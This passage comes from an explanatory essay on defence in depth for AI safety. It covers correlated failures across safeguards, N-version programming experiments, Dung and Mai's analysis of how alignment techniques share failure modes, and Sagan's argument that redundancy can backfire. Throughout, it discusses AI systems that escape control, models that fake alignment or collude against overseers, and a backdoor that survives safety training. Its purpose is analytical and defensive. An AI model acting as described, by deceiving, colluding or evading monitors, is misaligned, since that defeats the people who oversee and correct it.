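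Suppose the three probabilities are 10%, 20% and 5%. The risk of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. According to a summary of the paper on the EA Forum, halving any one of the probabilities halves the total risk, whatever its starting value. Better response might reduce the second probability from 20% to 10%, and better resilience might reduce the third from 5% to 2.5%. Either change alone gives a risk of one in 2,000. Halving all three gives one in 8,000.

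Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend significantly on every layer. The case for this depends on diminishing returns, because multiplying the probabilities doesn't by itself favour spreading the money. If each £10 million halved whichever probability it was spent on, £30 million would reduce the risk to one in 8,000 whether a government spread it across the layers or spent it all on response. But suppose the first £10 million spent on a layer halves its probability of failure, the second cuts the remainder by a quarter, and the third cuts what is then left by an eighth. Spending everything on response then gives a risk of about one in 3,000, while spreading the money still gives one in 8,000.

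Catastrophes short of extinction are also worth avoiding. Halving the first probability halves the number of catastrophes of every size, but halving the third doesn't help the victims of a catastrophe that some people survive. A government that cares about smaller disasters may therefore want to spend more than a third of its money on prevention.

Halving one probability halves the risk of extinction only if the other two stay the same, and they may not. Imagine 1,000 possible futures with the original figures. A catastrophe happens in 100 of them, goes global in 20, and kills everyone in one. Suppose better prevention removes 50 of the catastrophes, but only ones that the response would have contained anyway. This saves many lives, but 20 catastrophes still go global and one still kills everyone, so the risk of extinction is unchanged.

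*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies response and resilience to AI systems that escape human control. Gruetzemacher finds that the current literature focuses almost exclusively on alignment and prevention. He separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Response can't restore control in the impossible cases, so he calls for immediate investment in resilience to restrict what such a system could attack. If he is right that response and resilience are neglected, the first serious spending on them could achieve a lot, because returns tend to diminish as spending grows.

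### Kapoor and Narayanan's four lines

Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also think the effort is lopsided. In AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, they set out four lines of defence: alignment, control, downstream defences and resilience. Alignment changes the AI system itself, and control restricts it from outside. The Hungarian news site Origo lists sandboxes and human oversight as examples of control. Its example of a downstream defence, which protects possible victims, is a power company using AI to detect and repel an attack on its network. Its example of resilience is planning how to restore vital systems after a successful attack.

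Kapoor and Narayanan complain that AI developers and researchers endorse defence in depth in principle but give alignment by far the most attention and investment. They expect extra spending on control to do more good than extra spending on alignment. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, so in addition to new research, they want money to turn existing research into usable tools, and organisational changes to make sure people use them. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

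They need the other two lines because they think neither alignment nor control helps against malicious users. That claim is too strong for a model on a company's own servers, where a filter can still block some harmful requests. It is more convincing for open-weight models, whose safeguards a malicious user can remove.

Unlike Bowman, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are not preparing for superintelligence. Their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, called the idea incoherent as people usually conceive it and recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They now admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, but they still reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, and build defences against each. So people can support layering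 without agreeing on how dangerous AI will become, though the disagreement matters more when they choose which layer to fund next.

### What the case assumes

All these proposals assume the layers are switched on. If a filter stops 90% of harmful requests but the company runs it on only half its traffic, it misses 55% of them overall. If training independently fails 10% of the time, the two layers together let through 5.5% of harmful requests instead of the 1% the company might have advertised. Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism of OpenAI is of this kind, since a control method can't help if the company doesn't use it.

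The layers also have to work against the threat they face. Bowman suggests testing this by asking researchers who know about all the bumpers to build a deliberately misaligned model that can get past them. If they succeed, the developer knows it has a problem. Their failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because they will have tried only a few of the many ways a model can be misaligned.

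Lastly, the layers have to fail independently. Suppose each of six audits misses 30% of misaligned models. If the misses are independent, all six audits will miss a given misaligned model about 0.07% of the time (0.3⁶). But if 5% of misaligned models can evade every audit, the combined miss rate is at least 5%, nearly seventy times higher. Adding a seventh audit that those models can also fool won't bring it below 5%.

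## The view that layers count only if they fail for different reasons

Suppose a developer uses ten safety techniques, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. Dung and Mai contrast this with the opposite extreme, in which the techniques always fail together. All ten then fail one time in ten, so nine of them add nothing, and a single technique that failed one time in a hundred would be ten times safer.

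Real safeguards lie somewhere between these extremes. People who take this view accept the use of many imperfect layers, but they object to counting a layer before anyone has asked whether it still works when the others fail. Much of their best evidence comes from software engineers, who argued in the 1980s about whether several unreliable programs could be combined into one reliable system.

### The covariance rule

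Let A equal 1 when the first layer fails and 0 when it works, and define B in the same way for the second layer. The product A × B is 1 only when both fail, so its average is the chance of a joint failure. Statisticians define the *covariance* of A and B as the average of A × B minus the average of A times the average of B. Rearranging the definition gives

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(A, B).

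If two layers are independent, the covariance is zero and multiplying their failure rates gives the chance that both fail. If two layers each fail 10% of the time, the covariance can be anything from −1 percentage point, when they never fail together, to +9 points, when they always do. Hedges have a negative covariance, which was about −20 points for the self-check and the detector in the billing example.

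Suppose the billing company has several automated reviewers check the agent's commands, all running on the same language model. For 90% of harmful commands, each reviewer independently misses one in ten. The other 10% are in an obscure database language that the model misreads, and every reviewer misses those. Each reviewer therefore misses 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19% of harmful commands overall.

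A company that measured each reviewer's 19% failure rate and assumed independence would expect both reviewers to fail together 3.6% of the time (0.19²). The true figure is 10.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%), and the 7.3-point difference is the covariance between their failures.

| Reviewers | All fail, if independent | All fail, in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 0.69% | 10.09% |
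| 10 | 0.000006% | 10.00% |

With *n* reviewers, the true failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.1. Adding reviewers shrinks the first term almost to zero but doesn't change the second, so the failure rate can't fall below 10%.

The second reviewer does so badly because a harmful command that the first one misses is more likely to be in the obscure language. Out of 100 harmful commands, the first reviewer misses 19 on average, and 10 of those are in the obscure language. So the second reviewer misses 57% of the harmful commands that get past the first, compared with 19% of all harmful commands.

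The company would do better to attack the shared weakness. If it halved the proportion of commands that every reviewer misreads, two reviewers would fail together about 6% of the time, which beats an unlimited number of the old ones. It could also add something with different weaknesses, even if that safeguard is worse on its own. Imagine that it has one of the original reviewers and can add either of these:

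- A better automated reviewer on the same model, which misses 5% of ordinary harmful commands and all the obscure ones, or 14.5% overall.
- A tired human who misses 30% of harmful commands of every kind.

The joint failure rate is 10.5% with the better automated reviewer and 5.7% with the tired human. For the same reason, Dung and Mai think research should often favour a technique whose failures differ from those of the others, even over a more reliable one that fails in the same cases.

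### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

In the 1970s computer scientists proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. Duplication was already working well in hardware. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that hardware parts wear out independently, and that software won't necessarily fail in the same way. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in designing or writing it, and people who never meet can make the same mistake.

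Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what this does to the multiplication. Imagine a large population of programmers who could each write the program. For every input, let *d* be the proportion of their programs that would get it wrong, which amounts to a measure of how difficult the input is. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability *d*². Averaging over all the inputs gives

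P(both fail) = average of *d*² = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*.

The covariance rule applies here too, and the covariance is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never copied from each other or shared a textbook. In this model the two failures are independent on any given input, but to someone who doesn't know the input, one program's failure is evidence that it was probably a hard one, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

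In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini illustrate this with an invented program with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every version handles it correctly. The other four are rare, and each causes between 10% and 70% of versions to fail. A version picked at random fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%. Adding the second version therefore removes about a third of the failures, rather than the more than 99% that independence would predict.

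Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they calculated the consequences of several guesses. In one, every program handles about 99% of inputs correctly, and the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. A designer who assumes that versions fail independently would use five to get a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion runs, but the uneven difficulty raises the number needed to seventeen. In another case, at least half of the programs fail on the same few inputs, and the failure rate never falls below five in a million, however many versions the designer uses.

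Adding more versions of a program to a vote can make the result worse, because on an input that most programmers get wrong, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong. The same problem could arise if a company let its monitors vote on whether to halt an agent, but not if each safeguard could stop the harm alone.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, which earlier researchers had used and Knight and Leveson had corrected, and were told not to discuss the project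 with each other.

Knight and Leveson first required each program to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on one million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect joint failures on only about 126 tests given their individual failure rates, a tenth of the true number. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

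Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than others. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from California, also failed all of those. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Version 24, also from California, failed 260 tests, none of which any Virginia program failed. On these tests, version 24 would have covered every failure of version 8, while version 20 would have covered none. This difference could not have been predicted from how often each program failed alone.

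About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is either 180 degrees or zero. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. When the students named the parts they had found hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

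The experiment used one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other problems. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students complained that the programs were developed casually and tested inadequately. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than any for which the critics had published failure rates. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a method close to the one the critics recommended and again found that the failures weren't independent.

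The critics had mostly counted identical faults, which were rare in their own experiment. Counting those isn't enough, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson were puzzled to find programs failing together because of mistakes in apparently unrelated parts of the code. Similarly, a filter and a monitor might look nothing alike and still both fail on a very long conversation.

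### What diversity can still do

Combining separate versions still greatly improved reliability in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their average program failed 0.07% of the time, while the average three-version system built from their programs failed 0.004% of the time, about 17 times less. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.0001%, a much larger improvement.

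Littlewood and colleagues report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, multi-version systems were more reliable on average than single versions. But they warn that some of the three-version systems in Knight and Leveson's data were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of a particular system.

Designers can also try to make the failures differ. In Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), the teams use deliberately different methods, so an input that is hard for one team may be easy for another. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula then becomes a covariance between the difficulties the two teams face, which can be negative.

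For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of input. Programs written by method 1 fail on 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, and programs written by method 2 fail on 18% of the first and 2% of the second. Each program fails 10% of the time on its own, so two programs would fail together 1% of the time if their failures were independent. Two method 1 programs fail together 1.64% of the time, while a method 1 program and a method 2 program fail together only 0.36% of the time.

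Keeping teams apart can make some errors harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, which it considered an important way to catch errors in the requirements. If the requirements are wrong, every version that follows them will do the wrong thing. An AI company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to keep the people who build its monitor away from the people who train the model.

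Even identical copies sometimes help. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. This setup survived 82% of software failures, because many faults appear only in unusual circumstances and the two machines were rarely in the same state. So two monitors built on one model may be more useful if one reads the agent's reasoning and the other sees only its actions, though that wouldn't help with anything the model misunderstands in both the reasoning and the actions.

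The old question has become practical again because language models write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with generating many versions of a program from one specification. If one model writes them all, its misunderstandings are an obvious possible cause of shared failures.

Testing can expose common failures, as it did for Knight and Leveson, but it can't establish independence at the very low failure rates calculated by multiplying the rates of separate layers. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses requires about 4,600 uses without a failure. For a rate below once in ten billion, the same calculation gives about 46 billion uses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,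 therefore conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence in this range, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

### Seven alignment techniques

Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment, and they know of no earlier study devoted to it. They consider seven techniques. Three are familiar: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), debate and representation engineering. The other four are:

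- *RLAIF* replaces or supplements RLHF's human raters with another AI system, which rates the outputs against written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals in the world.
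- *Iterated amplification* has a person split a hard task into pieces that weaker AI systems can do, trains a better system on the result, and repeats.

The seven failure modes are conditions that could defeat many techniques at once. Developers may be unwilling to accept the safety tax (cost). AI may become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps (capability). Models may start pretending to be aligned early in training (deception), or work together against their overseers (collusion). Narrow training may cause broad misbehaviour (spread). Judging a task may be about as hard as doing it (judging). A model may learn the wrong lesson from its alignment training, such as being honest only in situations that resemble the training (lessons). In the table, "holds" means the technique doesn't have that failure mode.

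| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| RLAIF | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
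| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

In the first three rows, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical entries, and RLHF differs only on collusion, because its ratings come from people. Developers can add all three techniques to their usual training process at little expense, and Dung and Mai trace most of the shared weaknesses to that process. A developer that used all three might claim three layers of protection, but they might all fail if models learned to deceive early in training.

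Some experimental evidence supports this view. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. RLHF, further training on good examples, and training against deliberate attacks could together fail to remove the backdoor.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses but carry a high safety tax. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break up every task. They doubt that private companies will accept these drawbacks while competitors don't, so they look to publicly funded projects and to politics. A high safety tax is an unusual failure mode because it keeps a technique from being adopted, whereas a deceived judge makes a technique fail during a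 crisis. A government or a company can decide to adopt the technique anyway.

Representation engineering fits the pattern less well. Dung and Mai describe it as low-cost and list only two failure modes for it, but later they say its safety tax is moderate and group it with debate in a separate category. If their first description is right, a developer can get some variety in failure modes at a low safety tax.

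Combining techniques may also be difficult. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering all fit the usual way of building models. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment together, while today's models acquire most of their abilities first. Scientist AI needs a new design, although a developer could also keep its usual model and use Scientist AI as a guardrail around an ordinary agent. The guardrail might collude with the agent, which is why Dung and Mai mark collusion as unclear for Scientist AI.

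### Debate with representation engineering

Dung and Mai suggest layering debate with representation engineering, and the two mostly compensate for each other's weaknesses. How far a developer could rely on this depends on the reasons for judging that each technique has or lacks a given weakness.

Representation engineering is cheap, but debate needs several AI agents, several rounds and a human judge, and nobody has yet built it into a leading model. A developer has to pay for both to combine them, so if debate proves too expensive, only representation engineering is left.

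Dung and Mai suggest that debate could fail when AI systems are much more capable than their human judges. They compare a human judging superintelligent debaters to a gorilla judging a debate between humans. They think representation engineering would probably still work, because it acts on whatever internal patterns drive the AI's behaviour.

Debate is the safeguard against deception, because under idealised assumptions the honest side has a winning strategy. Representation engineering is applied after the model has developed its abilities, and by then a deceptive model might be able to fool it.

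*Collusion.* Both debaters could work together against the judge. Representation engineering doesn't depend on a second AI system.

Debate gives no particular protection against misbehaviour that spreads. Researchers have linked this kind of misbehaviour to patterns inside the model that resemble an "evil" persona, and representation engineering could probably suppress those patterns.

*Judging.* Debate depends on a person being able to tell which of two very capable systems is right. Representation engineering doesn't.

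Debate and representation engineering both fail. Debate relies on a model that is honest in training staying honest in real use, and representation engineering may teach a model to deceive more skilfully.

No failure mode is clearly covered by both techniques, so the pair works more like a hedge than like two layers. Deception and collusion together would defeat both techniques, and they may well occur together, because two debaters that were both pretending to be aligned would have an obvious reason to collude.

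### How far to trust the table

Dung and Mai ran no experiments. The entries are their own judgements, and they call the analysis highly exploratory and uncertain. Some of their reasons are weak. For instance, their main reason for judging that representation engineering avoids the capability problem is that it finds the relevant parts of the network, but finding those parts might become harder as models grow.

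The table entries in Dung and Mai's preprint don't always match their explanations. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion, but the table lists it as prone to neither. They also conclude that capability is a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table lists this as unclear. In their discussion, they write that representation engineering is prone to deception but not to debate's other weaknesses, although they have just found that both techniques are vulnerable to dangerous lessons from training.

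The 2026 version, published in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI, repeats the same table and mismatches. If the text is right rather than the table, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and Scientist AI has two instead of one. Deception and capability would then each defeat five of the seven techniques, which would strengthen the general worry about shared weaknesses and make the expensive alternatives less attractive. The finding about the three cheap techniques doesn't depend on any of the mismatched entries.

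Dung and Mai's definition of a shared failure mode requires only that each technique have a non-negligible chance of failing under the same condition, so techniques that share one needn't always fail together. Suppose that, in the reviewer example, each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of catching a command in the obscure language. Two reviewers would then fail together 3.4% of the time, and ten would do so about 0.01% of the time. The 10% floor exists only if every layer is certain to fail under the shared condition. The table doesn't show whether failure is certain or only possible. It also doesn't give the probability of any condition, so a technique with two likely failure modes could be worse than one with five unlikely ones.

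Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and other measures that limit the harm from a badly aligned model. Their argument is therefore a much stronger objection to relying on several training methods alone than to adding a sandbox, which doesn't depend on the model being honest. They call the omitted measures promising for this reason. But a misconfigured network could still defeat the sandbox and the monitor together, and an opponent who searches for such a weakness can deliberately cause a joint failure that would rarely happen by chance.

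## The view that extra safeguards can increase risk

A second automated reviewer with the same blind spot as the first adds very little protection, but it does no damage. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that an extra safeguard can be worse than useless. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure, however much officials wanted the public to see them acting. He gave three reasons:

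- **Common-mode error.** An added component can bring a fault that defeats all the others. A new guard may be working for the terrorists, for example.
- **Social shirking.** People do a job less carefully when they know that others are doing it too.
- **Overcompensation.** An organisation that feels protected takes more risk.

### Engines that can catch fire

Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine. On each flight, every engine has a 1% chance of stopping, independently of the others. It also has a 0.01% chance of a fire that destroys the aircraft, whatever the other engines are doing. With *n* engines, the total risk is approximately

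0.01ⁿ + *n* × 0.0001.

| Engines | All engines stop | Destructive fire | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.0301% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The second engine makes the aircraft more than thirty times safer. After that, almost no risk of total engine failure remains, but each further engine still adds a risk of fire. If fires were ten times rarer, three engines would be best, with a total risk of about 0.003%. The best number of engines therefore depends on how often an added engine causes a disaster, which is hard to measure because such disasters are rare.

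Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, reports that Boeing made this argument for giving its 777 two engines, though with very different probabilities. He also describes a real case in which one engine's failure disabled several backups. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines still provided ample thrust, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, and the crew lost normal control of the aircraft.

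Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thinks Sagan overemphasised such pitfalls. He separates failures that one component causes in another, such as the DC-10 explosion, from failures with a common external cause, such as when volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 in 1982. Adding an engine creates another possible source of shrapnel, but it doesn't make an eruption more likely.

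Each new guard, like each new engine, adds a risk of its own. If each guard independently has a 0.1% chance of being an infiltrator, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of containing at least one, and a force of fifty has about a 5% chance. Similarly, each extra backup of the billing company's records gives a thief another place to steal them from.

### Relaxing because others are checking

NASA's Genesis space capsule crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that nobody found the mistake partly because so many people were checking. This is a guess, and a misunderstanding shared by all the reviewers would explain why they missed it just as well.

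There is better evidence that people sometimes make less effort in groups. *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (Shepperd, 1993) reviews research on people who combine their work, and traces the lost effort to people who see no value in contributing, think their contribution won't affect the result, or think contributing demands too much of them. A reviewer who knows that three colleagues will read the same code could easily decide that one more careful reading won't matter. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) applies this thinking to backups. It contrasts the engineering view that safety rises steadily with the number of backups with the view that people's performance depends on how reliable they think the rest of the system is.

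But shirking has to be severe to cancel the whole benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of harmful commands. If two independent reviewers each relax and miss 20%, both miss only 4% of them. The pair does worse than the single reviewer only if each misses more than about 32%, because 0.32² is about 10%.

The people who maintain a filter might put less effort into it because a monitor is also running. An engineer might also check a change less carefully before approving it, on the assumption that the sandbox will contain any problem.

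### Taking more risk because of the protection

Sagan's last mechanism is better known as *risk compensation*, in which people take more risk because a safeguard makes them feel protected. This can make a safeguard harmful even if it works as intended.

Suppose the billing agent damages a customer's records once in every 1,000 tasks, and the company gives it 1,000 tasks a month. A new safeguard reduces this to once in every 10,000 tasks, and the company then trusts the agent with 20,000 tasks a month. The agent now damages two customers' records a month instead of one, even though each task is ten times less likely to cause damage.

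We can blame the safeguard for this only if it caused the growth. If the company would have moved to 20,000 tasks anyway, 20 customers a month would have had their records damaged without the safeguard, which prevented 18 of those cases. The company also gets twenty times as much work done, which may be worth an extra set of damaged records. The extra work is a much weaker defence if the harm is a large number of deaths.

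The classic evidence comes from road safety. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that seat-belt laws were associated with more aggressive driving, which partly offset the belts' protection. Another study linked helmet rules in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further, proposing that people have a target level of risk and respond to safety devices by taking enough extra risk to return to it. If he were right, seat belts would not make people any safer in the long run. But a partial offset like the one Peltzman found still leaves people safer than they were without the belts.

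Risk compensation also doesn't happen everywhere. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a review by Hedlund in 2000 found it in some settings and not in others, depending on four things:

- how visible the safety measure is
- how much effect people think it has
- whether they have a motive to change their behaviour
- how much control they have over the situation.

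An AI company seems likely to meet all four conditions. It knows what safeguards it has installed, it presumably believes in them, its competitors give it a reason to move faster, and it decides how widely to use its models. This is only an analogy, since nearly all the research concerns people's own health and safety. A company that takes too much risk with an AI system may leave other people to suffer the consequences, so it could have less reason for restraint than a driver.

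Large organisations can become overconfident. NASA had long known about problems with the Space Shuttle's O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets. Each O-ring had a second one behind it, and no failure had ever breached both. Downer suggests that NASA went ahead with the 1986 *Challenger* launch partly because it trusted this backup.

### Bunn's reply

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear-security specialist at Harvard, replied to Sagan in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agrees that guards affect each other's performance, and he adds three more ways in which hiring could backfire. A site might make its existing guards work longer hours until they are overtired, hire new ones in a hurry with weaker background checks and less training, or hold down pay to cover the cost, so that guards feel less valued. Interviews with guards and other sources gave some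 evidence that all three had happened at some US nuclear plants after 2001.

But Bunn points out that larger forces can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run away from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they thought they could win. A larger force can also have two people present whenever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. One traitor is a serious problem among five guards fighting three attackers, but probably not among twenty.

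Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each one's effectiveness is zero. Bunn shows that this result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 (he also tries 0.95), the second guard lowers it from 75% to about 64%, and the third to about 54%.

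In another of his models, a lone guard at a large site is 10% effective. Each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2 until there are ten, after which further guards reduce it.

If each of *n* guards independently stops an attack with probability *e*, the force stops it with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The four models then give these results:

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Grow, then decline |
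|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |

In Sagan's model, the best force has two guards. With a multiplier of 0.85, the best has five, and a sixth makes almost no difference. With 0.95, extra guards soon stop helping much but do no noticeable harm at these sizes. Bunn's chart ends at 15 guards, and beyond that the 0.85 model gets much worse, falling to about 18% with 30 guards. Multiplying therefore removes the sudden collapse at six guards, but a force can still have too many.

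Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many sites around the world have large guard forces, which suggests that experienced people don't believe guards become useless after the first few. This isn't very strong evidence, since Sagan argues that such people add guards too readily. Bunn's stronger point is that nobody had public data on the size of these effects. The curve might also differ between countries and types of site.

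He also objects to measuring effectiveness against an unspecified threat. A force that reliably beats three attackers may lose to ten, so extra guards who add little against a small attack may be essential against a large one. Nuclear regulators therefore specify the attack a site must be able to defeat.

Bunn wants to settle the question with realistic tests. US nuclear sites already staged mock attacks, using equipment similar to laser tag, and could compare the results for forces of different sizes. One weakness of these tests is that guards who know an exercise is under way are less likely to shirk. Bunn recommends that independent teams design the tests, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. Computer simulations were less useful. One widely used program relied on records of past battles between small units and wasn't designed to include shirking, so its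 results favored having more guards.

### Simulating the three mechanisms

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a simulation. In a conference version of the model, a country starts with eight guards but needs ten. Administrators keep hiring until they think security has reached the desired level, although they take time to notice changes. This hiring policy works when the model includes none of Sagan's mechanisms.

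Ghaffarzadegan then added each mechanism separately. With common-mode error, security improved at first, then fell before reaching the target. The administrators responded by hiring more guards, which let in more infiltrators. Social shirking alone made the force inefficient but didn't lower security for long. When infiltration was also possible, shirking made it worse because the administrators had to hire more people. He counts both results as support for Sagan.

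When administrators felt secure, they opened more risky facilities, and when security fell, they used the facilities less. But they kept expanding until their defences were only just adequate, which left the system vulnerable to infiltrators. Overcompensation alone did not cause the backfire, and starting with weaker terrorists only delayed it.

These results depend heavily on the numbers Ghaffarzadegan chose. In his model, administrators can properly supervise only ten guards. Increasing the force from ten guards to twelve raises each guard's chance of being an infiltrator from 0.05% to 1%, which more than doubles the terrorists' power. When he let the capacity to supervise guards grow with the force, adding guards no longer backfired.

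He also assumes severe shirking. With twelve guards, each is only 70% as effective as one of the original ten, so together they do the work of 8.4. Twenty guards do the work of 11. Hiring a few extra guards therefore makes the system worse, and it recovers only because the administrators keep hiring. The simulation calculates the effects of Sagan's mechanisms at a given strength, but it can't establish how strong they are at any real site, which is what Bunn wanted to know.

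### Complexity

Every added safeguard is one more thing for designers and operators to understand. Four safeguards form six pairs that might interfere with each other, while ten form 45. If each of the ten can be working or broken, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and few companies will test them all.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and pass failures on quickly. Downer reports Perrow's view that the Space Shuttle's many backups made its workings mysterious even to its designers. Some of the added parts only manage the others. If an airliner's engine stops, for example, an electronic supervisor has to detect this, cut off the fuel, adjust the rudder and make up for the lost thrust. A backup supervisor would require another part to choose between the two, so the design eventually relies on a part that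 has no backup.

People can also make the wrong choice. In 1989, after one engine failed on a twin-engine British Midland Boeing 737, the pilots shut down the working one, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. In 2005, a faulty sensor made a Boeing 777 pitch upwards after it left Perth in Australia. The sensor had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a failed sensor would always output zero volts. This one output a high voltage, which the computer did not handle correctly.

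Backups can also hide failures. Downer describes a rudder control on the Boeing 737 that had a main slide and a reserve slide. The reserve was rarely needed, so it could break without anyone noticing and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster. The billing company's filter could have the same problem. If the agent's training stops nearly every harmful request, months might pass before anyone discovers that the filter has stopped working.

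Norman adds that safeguards that get in the way of work encourage conscientious employees to bypass them, for example by propping open locked doors with waste baskets or writing down passwords that are too long to remember. Each new safeguard can increase this temptation, and an organisation under constant pressure to save time and money may gradually weaken the safeguards it already has.

Still, some safeguards don't make a system harder to understand. If the company permanently removes the agent's ability to delete records, it has one less action to worry about. The objection applies much more strongly to a new automated monitor with its own permissions, settings and software updates.

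### Safeguards that only postpone failure

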